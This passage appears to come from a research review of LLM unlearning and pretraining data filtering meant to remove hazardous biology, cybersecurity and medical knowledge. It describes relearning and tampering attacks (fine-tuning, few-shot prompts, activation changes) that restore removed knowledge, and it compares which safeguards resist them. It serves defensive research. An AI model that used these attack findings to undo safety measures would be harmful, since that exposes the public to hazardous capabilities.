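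The answer format can reverse the ranking of methods. In another test, Feng and colleagues looked for the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer. When the model had to choose among four letters, RMU and NPO both made the right answer slightly harder to elicit than it was from the original model. When the model had to write the answer, RMU again made it harder to elicit, but NPO made it easier.

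Feng and colleagues ask that a test add as little information to the model as possible and reflect how people will use the model. This means stating how much information an attack could inject, giving every attack the same limit, and reporting results in several answer formats. They also recommend testing for memorisation. If an unlearned model has still memorised a passage, the unlearning has failed, but passing the test proves little.

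The critique is a good reason to doubt small recoveries and results measured only by multiple-choice scores. It is a weaker objection to Hu and colleagues' result on missing book titles, because a model could not get the titles from an answer pattern. Deeb and Roger ran the necessary check on RTT for the birthdays, using a model that had never seen them, but they had no such model for WMDP.

### Comparing with a model that never learned it

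The remedy is to run the same attack on a model trained without the forget set, as in the control described earlier. If the unlearned model reaches a higher accuracy, or reaches the same accuracy in fewer steps, the knowledge behind that difference was already in its weights.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, did this with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled pictures, and made them forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so its accuracy wouldn't show whether it had forgotten it. A network retrained without the 500 pictures classified just under half of them correctly.

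Several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, brought accuracy down to around that level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the networks on the retain set alone. The unlearned networks' accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's accuracy hardly changed. The fine-tuning cannot have taught the unlearned networks to recognise those pictures, because it would have taught the retrained network too.

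This is the clearest demonstration of hidden knowledge in this literature, though it concerns individual pictures rather than a field such as virology. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran the same control on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using TOFU. They scored how much of the forgotten answers each model could reproduce. For the attack in the table below, they fine-tuned the models on both forget and retain data. The utility scores are from before the attack, and FRP is their own method.

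| Model | Forgotten text reproduced, before attack | After attack | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| FRP, strong setting | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
| FRP, milder setting | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

The model in the first row had never seen the answers, and it barely improved even though the attack used forget data. Nearly all of RMU's rise to 0.742 must therefore come from knowledge it had kept, rather than from answers the attack taught it again. The facts about these authors were also added by fine-tuning, which should make them easier to remove.

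There is no Zephyr-7B that never read about viruses, so for WMDP this control needs a model pretrained on filtered data.

### Why the knowledge comes back so easily

Researchers can watch recovery happen in very small networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", which can be read directly from the weights. They made each network forget one clause and compared its weights for that clause before and after, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one.

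After gradient ascent the distance was at most 0.002, although the network no longer recognised the clause at all. Fine-tuning on examples of the clause restored it in a median of 7 passes through the data. Fine-tuning only on the other clauses restored it within 60 passes in 46% of cases. Kodama and colleagues also found that the weights moved during recovery in almost exactly the opposite direction to their movement during unlearning. Random drift would not do this, so training on the other clauses must pull the network back towards its original arrangement.

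The exception was a new network trained to imitate the original on only the other clauses. Its weights for the missing clause did not resemble the original's, and fine-tuning on the other clauses never restored that clause.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set vary. A few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

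Using a simplified linear model of training, they derive the share of the change along component k that an attack of n steps will undo:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·n),

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. Suppose an attack is just long enough to undo 90% of the change along one component. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack undoes only about 2%. The dominant components are shared by many different texts, so fine-tuning on almost any related text affects them. An unlearning method that works mainly through them is making the change that is easiest to reverse.

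The weights may also help explain why some unlearning is easily undone. Shankar and colleagues describe work which found that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights can undo the unlearning. One remedy is to train against the worst such change, but this helped inconsistently in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the networks that resisted relearning had moved further from their original weights.

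Chen and colleagues object that distance can be misleading, because random damage can also change a model's weights a lot. They think it matters more which weights change. Fine-tuning can adjust a weight only if the fine-tuning text activates the input to that weight, so changes to weights that only the forgotten material uses should survive fine-tuning on other material. They scored 30 unlearned models on this property, and the score correlated at −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. The argument is weaker if the attacker has some of the forgotten text, because that text activates the inputs to those weights.

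These accounts fit together fairly well. In each, unlearning makes a shallow change to parts of the model that also process ordinary text, and further training on ordinary text reverses that change. But the evidence from large models is mostly correlational, and Xiao and colleagues' formula depends on an approximation that ignores much of how real networks train. A better test of these explanations is whether methods based on them withstand attack.

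### Whether the newer methods resist relearning

Some unlearning methods do hold up, at least against the attacks that researchers have tried. Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to use the minor ones. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP breaking makes the outputs of the model's MLPs, the parts thought to hold facts, perpendicular to the original outputs. CIR, by Sondej and Yang, removes dominant components from the weight updates. Xiao and colleagues tested the results with RTT, using 80% of the facts for T. The figures are accuracy before and after the attack, in percent.

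| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 45.5 to 56.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 64.6 to 65.0 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 | 63.8 to 64.7 |

Combining all three techniques is a large improvement on the methods of 2024. On cybersecurity, the combined model ended with about 20% of the original model's accuracy above chance, compared with about 91% for the RMU model. On biology, its accuracy ended close to chance, and its MMLU score barely changed. The facts also came from pretraining, which is the harder case.

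Most of the resistance to the attack seems to come from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%, and CIR without MCU was far more resistant than RMU. Xiao and colleagues' version of RMU may not have been well tuned, since it lowered MMLU scores by 8 to 20 points, whereas Li and colleagues' version lowered them by about one point on Zephyr-7B. Xiao and colleagues report similar benefits from MCU on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but they did not test jailbreaks or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), which has restored unlearned knowledge in other work.

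Chen and colleagues' method, FRP, sets to zero the weights that matter most to the forget set and least to the retain set. In the TOFU table above, its strong setting came closest to the model that never saw the data, but it reduced utility considerably. On WMDP cybersecurity, FRP lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain data did not raise it again. However, the model kept more than half of its above-chance accuracy and lost 12 points on MMLU. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off in image classifiers, where the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, and even TAR added no resistance.

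*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) defines a margin that stays negative as long as the model suppresses the forgotten answer, and proves a limit on how far an attack can raise it. The limit grows with the number and size of the attacker's training steps, so it no longer guarantees a negative margin once the attacker trains for long enough. The proof also covers only the margin, while the experiments measure how much of the forgotten text the model reproduces.

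Any claim that a model resists attack depends on the attacker's budget. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fixes the budget at five passes over 50 forget documents and acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. A small fixed budget is reasonable there because the paper uses the attack only to rank methods. Deeb and Roger used a larger attack, with six passes over 628 facts. If each question is about 100 tokens long, their attack still used fewer than 400,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million.

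## Filtering documents before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford trained several language models on filtered text for *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025, ICLR 2026). These models provide the control that earlier relearning tests on WMDP lacked, and they show how well filtering works as a safeguard.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

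Most of the training text came from DCLM, a collection of English web pages. O'Brien and colleagues used about 500 billion tokens of it, in 409,935,485 documents. Processing every document with a large language model would take a lot of compute, so they built a filter with a low-compute first stage and a more careful second stage.

The first stage is a blocklist of keywords. The researchers took 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, list the scientific terms in each. The model then judged whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. To exclude terms that were too common in general biology, the researchers also required that at least 40% of a term's occurrences come from papers in the forget set. This left 6,178 terms. Many are names of viruses or laboratory materials rarely used outside research, but the list also includes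 "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". A text search flags every document that contains at least two of the terms.

The second stage is a classifier that is run only on the flagged documents. It is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model well suited to sorting texts, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The expert labels covered only scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might miss the same knowledge in a news story or lecture notes. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a language model to rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and used Llama to label about 75,000 flagged web pages.

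The classifier processes long documents in pieces and estimates the probability that each piece is hazardous. If any estimate exceeds the threshold, the filter removes the whole document. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter could remove a document even if the classifier rated every piece about 98% likely to be harmless.

Training started with the 500 billion tokens of web text and ended with an "annealing" phase of 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing data was more web pages, and the rest was mainly research papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following exercises. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology to make the comparison worthwhile.

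They focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every flagged document, which is 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the first phase, but in the second it removes only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejects, which are 4.96% of the total. The two filtered models are therefore more alike than their names suggest, since their training differs only in the last eleventh.

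Filtering takes little computation compared with training. Using the classifier in both phases would add 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model, and the weak filter adds 0.61%. Neither figure applies to the strong filter, which never runs the classifier. About half of the 0.83% comes from generating artificial documents to train the classifier. A developer would not have to repeat this step for a larger corpus, so O'Brien and colleagues are probably right to expect filtering to add a smaller percentage for bigger models.

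### How many harmless documents go too

A filter can miss hazardous documents or flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents it flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. On a test set of WMDP's papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages labelled by Llama, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%.

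The second test set had 10,809 hazardous documents and 19,521 harmless ones. At those rates, the blocklist flagged about 10,600 of the hazardous documents and missed about 200, but it also flagged about 13,500 of the harmless ones.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many harmless web documents the blocklist removed. It removed 8.42% of 409,935,485 documents, or about 34.5 million. If 44% of those were hazardous, 15.2 million were hazardous and 19.3 million were harmless. With a precision of 58%, 14.4 million would be harmless.

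These numbers could be far off, because nobody measured precision on the corpus itself. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a much higher share than on the web, which inflates the measured precision. But many of the harmless test documents were biology papers or pages the blocklist had already flagged, which lowers it.

The classifier provides another estimate of how many documents flagged by the blocklist were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model using both filtering stages throughout, with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5 so that the filter removed only documents the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not. This removed 0.94% of the web documents, or about 3.9 million. If only those were hazardous, about 30.7 million of the 34.5 million documents the blocklist flagged were harmless, or nearly nine in ten.

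The samples O'Brien and colleagues examined make a high error rate plausible. The filter had removed a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and an exercise about monitoring droughts. Most of what it removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked harmless. It had also removed a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, the kind of paper a doctor might want a model to know. Removing only the hazardous tokens in a document would waste less text.

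O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much because their main aim was to miss nothing. The models' general ability suffered little, so the researchers came to think that filtering too little is the more common danger. However, their tests of general ability might not detect the loss of a few medical papers, so this view applies mainly to ordinary uses of a model.

### The models and their rivals

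O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with the same design and settings. Filtering leaves less text, so they repeated some of the remaining documents when training the filtered models to reach the same total. Any large difference between the models should therefore come from the documents removed.

None of the models was trained as a chatbot, and none is strong for its size. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the WMDP biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 72.4%. So filtering had less hazardous knowledge to keep out than it would in a good commercial model.

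O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after pretraining. This method turns the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. They also made a second version that added latent adversarial training (LAT). They chose these methods because an earlier benchmark, *Model Tampering Attacks*, had found circuit breaking the hardest to undo by tampering. They left out TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, because it takes a lot of compute and tends to damage the model's writing.

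O'Brien and colleagues did not test RMU or refusal training. Circuit breaking is similar to RMU, so its results are a reasonable guess at how RMU would do, though the two methods use different targets and change different parts of the model. The experiment has no similar stand-in for refusal training. A model that has never learned to hold a conversation would need more training before it could refuse sensibly, which may be why they left refusal training out. The experiment is a good test of filtering against circuit breaking, but it cannot by itself rank filtering, unlearning and refusal training.

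### Answering without the knowledge

Models can answer many WMDP questions correctly from the wording of the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large open models only the four options for each question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

All three models chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three models guessing independently would all be right on only about 20. These 405 are the shortcut questions, and the other 868 form the robust version of the test. The scores on each part, in percent, were:

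| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The filtered models still answered about half of the shortcut questions correctly, so the 41% score on the full test overstates the weakly filtered model's knowledge. The same problem affects most unlearning results on WMDP, which also use the full test.

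The robust version may throw out some good questions. A model that knows virology can sometimes use that knowledge to recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question. The filtered models lost a lot of accuracy on the shortcut questions, which suggests that the unfiltered model answered them partly from knowledge.

For the fill-in version, known as a cloze test, O'Brien and colleagues put the question in the prompt, add each of the four answers in turn, and compute

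score(answer) = (1/n) · log p(answer | question),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing just because they have more tokens. They had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with the option "all of the above". Guessing still scores 25%.

Another possible flaw is that the filter removed examples of exam questions along with the biology, making filtered models worse at taking tests. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice exercises that they had screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions and the gap between them stayed at about ten, so the filtered model scored lower mostly because it lacked biology knowledge.

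### Scores before any attack

The next table compares the filters before any attack, in percent. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | Robust WMDP | Fill-in WMDP | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier used in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

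On the fill-in test, every filter brought the model down to about the level of guessing. On the robust questions, the weak filter only halved the model's accuracy above chance, from 18 points to 9. EleutherAI says its best filters bring WMDP accuracy close to random chance, which is fair for the fill-in test but generous for the robust questions. The remaining 9 points could come from hazardous knowledge that the filter missed, from ordinary biology, or from subtler clues in the answer options. The fill-in result makes the last explanation fairly likely.

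The filters are hard to rank. With 868 robust questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the differences between the filters on that test could be due to chance. But the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by nearly two points, so EleutherAI prefers the weak one.

The weak filter's higher general average should not count for much either. Nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. O'Brien and colleagues report 52% for the unfiltered model in another comparison, so LAMBADA scores seem to vary a good deal between evaluations. It is safer to conclude that removing 8% of the documents did no visible harm outside biology.

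Circuit breaking did better than filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the fill-in ones, with a similarly small effect on general ability. It likely did better on multiple choice because it scrambles the model's processing of anything that looks like hazardous biology, so the model can't use clues in the options. A filtered model processes the question normally and makes an educated guess. If the aim is for the model to behave as though it had never been trained on the papers, filtering comes closer.

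The results were also mixed when the attacker could only change the prompt. In the first attack, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions before each new one. Filtering worked better than no safeguard, but circuit breaking worked better than filtering. In the second, they searched for a string of text that would bring out correct answers on 32 practice questions, then put it before the test questions. Filtering worked better than circuit breaking on average against this attack. In these tests, filtering therefore had no clear advantage over circuit breaking for a model behind an API.

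### Fine-tuning on hazardous and harmless text

The advantage appears when the attacker can change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP biology forget set, which contains the papers that the test questions came from. They trained on the papers for two epochs, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total, and repeated the attack four times on each model.

Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one at the end. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning.

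The circuit-broken models needed far less text to recover the knowledge than the filtered models needed to learn it. If circuit breaking had removed the knowledge, the circuit-broken models should have needed about as much text, so most of what they regained must have been in the weights already. The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology, which may explain part of the difference, because a model with less background may learn virology more slowly. But this seems unlikely to explain such a quick recovery.

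EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. This is a modest standard, because a model could regain most of the lost knowledge and still meet it. EleutherAI hopes filtering will work against attackers who have little good data, but does not expect it to work against those with an unlimited amount.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards, since those had generally failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The difference in attack size was smaller, with their attack using about 160,000 training examples, counting repeats, and the largest earlier attacks in their survey using at most 64,000. More importantly, circuit breaking failed early in the same experiment, with the same base model and data.

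An attacker might also fine-tune a model on the documents the filter removed. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had rated most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised WMDP scores less than the WMDP papers used in the main attack did, especially on the fill-in test. They point out that an attacker with all the removed documents would probably do better.

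In a third experiment, they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology. The filtered models' WMDP scores did not change. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT, just as RMU had when Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their models on ordinary web text.

This may be the most useful result for a developer who releases open weights. Many people fine-tune such models, and doing so could unintentionally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking. A filtered model would still lack the knowledge unless someone trained it on the filtered-out material.

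The filtered models' one weak point was direct changes to their activations. When O'Brien and colleagues applied changes optimised on 32 practice questions, the models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test. They did not improve in the same way on the fill-in test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes helped the models exploit the multiple-choice format. Nobody has confirmed this, but the changes could hardly have contained the answers to hundreds of other questions.

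### Filtering together with circuit breaking

A developer can filter data before pretraining and apply circuit breaking afterward. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, and the combination was more resistant than filtering alone to attacks that put solved examples in the prompt and to attacks that altered the model's activations. Circuit breaking also gave some protection when the prompt contained the hazardous information, a case filtering can't protect against.

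Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave little extra protection against fine-tuning, with at best a slight improvement on the fill-in test. This is expected, because fine-tuning soon removes circuit breaking and leaves the attacker with a filtered model. Circuit breaking mostly hinders attackers who can only write prompts, while filtering mostly hinders those who have the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and mixed the results into the annealing phase. In one version the errors were too subtle for a layperson to notice, and in another they were so extensive that the text was close to nonsense. The false papers slightly slowed the models' relearning on the multiple-choice test, but otherwise they did not help, and they often raised the WMDP score. O'Brien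 and colleagues suspect that biology-like text made the models better at guessing. The rewritten papers may also have contradicted one another too much to teach any consistent falsehood.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and focused more on the choice of classifier.

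One study tested six methods of identifying harmful documents. The method that used the most compute prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag documents that broke a written set of rules about harmful content. Another used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples. A third compared how well two models predicted a document, one trained heavily on weapons-related text and the other not. If the specialised model predicted the text much better, the document was probably harmful. The methods that used the least compute searched for pairs of words associated with harmful content or for names on a list.

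To score most of these methods, Chen and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* scored 0.61 to 0.73, but the comparison is unfair to the blocklist because the test documents were so different. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they produced harmful text by having a version of Claude without refusals answer WMDP questions, and used Claude's answers to ordinary science questions as the harmless text. These two sets are probably much easier to separate than real web pages.

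Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small model to scan it. They also tried removing documents with many names from the list, which made no consistent difference. Separately, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents the small model flagged. This should have reduced mistakes, but the model trained on the resulting text scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered text.

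The classifier with the best F1 score produced a useless filter. Chen and colleagues think the artificial test documents may have differed too much from real ones, and that simple instructions may not capture what makes a document harmful. This failure is a good reason to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered text, even though that takes much more compute than scoring the classifier.

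Using the small classifier alone, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents for each. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

At the chosen threshold, filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisy, and some other thresholds did lower them.

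The results of Anthropic's study and *Deep Ignorance* are closer than their headline figures suggest. Anthropic's filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance, while the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% (weak) and 46% (strong) of it on WMDP's full set of biology questions. Anthropic's models also had very little knowledge to begin with. Their 33.7% accuracy is well below the 46% that a model could get on the biology questions by choosing the longest option, so they had probably not learned that shortcut.

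Two teams with different classifiers and different training text both reduced hazardous knowledge without a measurable loss elsewhere, which makes the basic result more credible. Chen and colleagues left testing whether their filtered models would resist fine-tuning to future work. O'Brien and colleagues cite a smaller test of this kind by Lee and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind MUSE. Lee's team trained models of up to 500 million parameters to imitate other models on filtered text, attacked them with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning, and reached conclusions similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*.

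### Which developers say they filter

Several large developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from 2025 for these models:

| Developer | Models | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 3 | Open |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Open |
| OpenAI | deep research, o3 and o4-mini | Closed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed |

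They found that none of these documents gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how well it had worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the developer removed a tenth of the corpus or a handful of websites. EleutherAI suggests that companies keep quiet about their training data to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits. Those reasons are understandable, but the secrecy means that public evidence on filtering depends on much smaller models.

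Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to release the weights by 4 November. The model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training corpus and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model is rewarded for success at practice tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

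The nine-point drop is small. The model still succeeded on about four fifths of the test and was better at cyberattacks than Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, and a good programmer can work out much of what an attacker needs to know. Detailed facts about viruses are probably easier to isolate, because fewer documents contain them. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing documents and how much from the missing practice.

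AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for publishing a model's weights. AISI tested filtering on models of proteins and found that it was effective and selective, but that its effects did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

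## RMU and filtering under the same test as models grow

O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attacks on filtered and circuit-broken models, but left out RMU and trained models of only one size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with filtering at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They also tried filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which made more difference in their results than the choice between RMU and document filtering.

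### Removing the medical words and keeping the document

Even the largest of these models was too small to show much hazardous knowledge, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of medicine and keep knowledge of biology, which overlaps with it. Their definition of medicine includes diagnosis, treatment, human physiology and virology, but not public health or psychology. They trained every model from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They measured medical knowledge mainly by prediction loss on articles from PubMed, a database of medical papers.

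Medical text is scattered across the web. Only 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, according to the classifier. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still lets through medical sentences in documents that are mainly about something else.

Token filtering takes out only the medical parts. Rathi and Radford tested two versions. With loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as input, but training ignores how well it predicts them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", where "inserted the catheter" counts as medical. Both versions train the model to predict "before lunch". With loss masking, the model can use the words about the catheter to do so, and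 it may learn some medicine that way. Removal prevents this but makes the training text less coherent.

The comparison of token and document filtering used models of 521 million parameters, trained with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same increase in medical loss, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did.

### How the tokens got their labels

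Labelled tokens are harder to find or produce than labelled documents, so Rathi and Radford started with an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic. One language model described each feature, and another picked out the medical descriptions. Dropping features with unreliable descriptions left 600. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these far above their average level. The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one, which helped to catch whole phrases.

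Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It combines two language models of 224 million parameters, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides of "virus" help show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. On web pages it reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues used for their filter.

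A sparse autoencoder may have no suitable features for a narrow hazardous topic, so Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents. These classifiers still worked as filters, but slightly less well, and the gap grew with model size. Random mistakes in the labels did more damage. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective.

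### Compute slowdown

It is hard to tell from a difference in loss how much medicine a model has failed to learn, so Rathi and Radford converted loss into compute. Suppose a developer trains a model on filtered text with an amount of compute C. Let C₀ be the compute that an ordinary model, trained on unfiltered text, needs to reach the same medical loss. Then

compute slowdown = C / C₀.

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, which means that training the filtered model took about 30 times as much compute as training an ordinary model to the same level of medical knowledge. Token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000.

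The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute. Write it as a·C^(−α) for unfiltered models and b·C^(−γ) for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

compute slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − γ/α).

Rathi and Radford found that γ was smaller than α on medical text, so the slowdown rises with C. For example, if γ were half of α, a hundred times more compute would raise the slowdown tenfold.

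The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30 because it seems to depend on extending the curve past its last measured point. In this kind of training, compute grows with the square of model size, so the largest model took about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An ordinary model with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would be smaller than any in the series. Still, a slowdown above 900 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text worse than an ordinary model of 61 million parameters.

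The largest models were also tested on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. All the filtered models scored near chance on both sets, without a noticeable loss in subjects unrelated to biology. Their written answers differed more than their scores. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria, and the model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

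In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. A developer who filtered only the last part of the corpus to save effort would therefore lose most of the benefit.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for the effect of scale. It compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between them widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the ones kept. Five billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

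### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer who filters out a subject such as botulism may still want the model to refuse questions about it, since the model may otherwise give confident but wrong answers. One might expect filtering to make refusal harder to train, because the model might not recognise the subject. Consistent with this, earlier work found that models that saw less toxic language in pretraining were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests.

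Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary instructions normally, then trying them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it rarely refused anything else. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. Document filtering made refusal less selective, and the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

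They think token removal helps because the model only has to distinguish text like its training data from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are being used harmfully. In another experiment that fits this explanation, simple classifiers could tell medical from non-medical text about equally well from the activations of filtered and unfiltered models, but token filtering made it harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a token-filtered model to refuse a whole subject, but would have trouble making it refuse only part of one.

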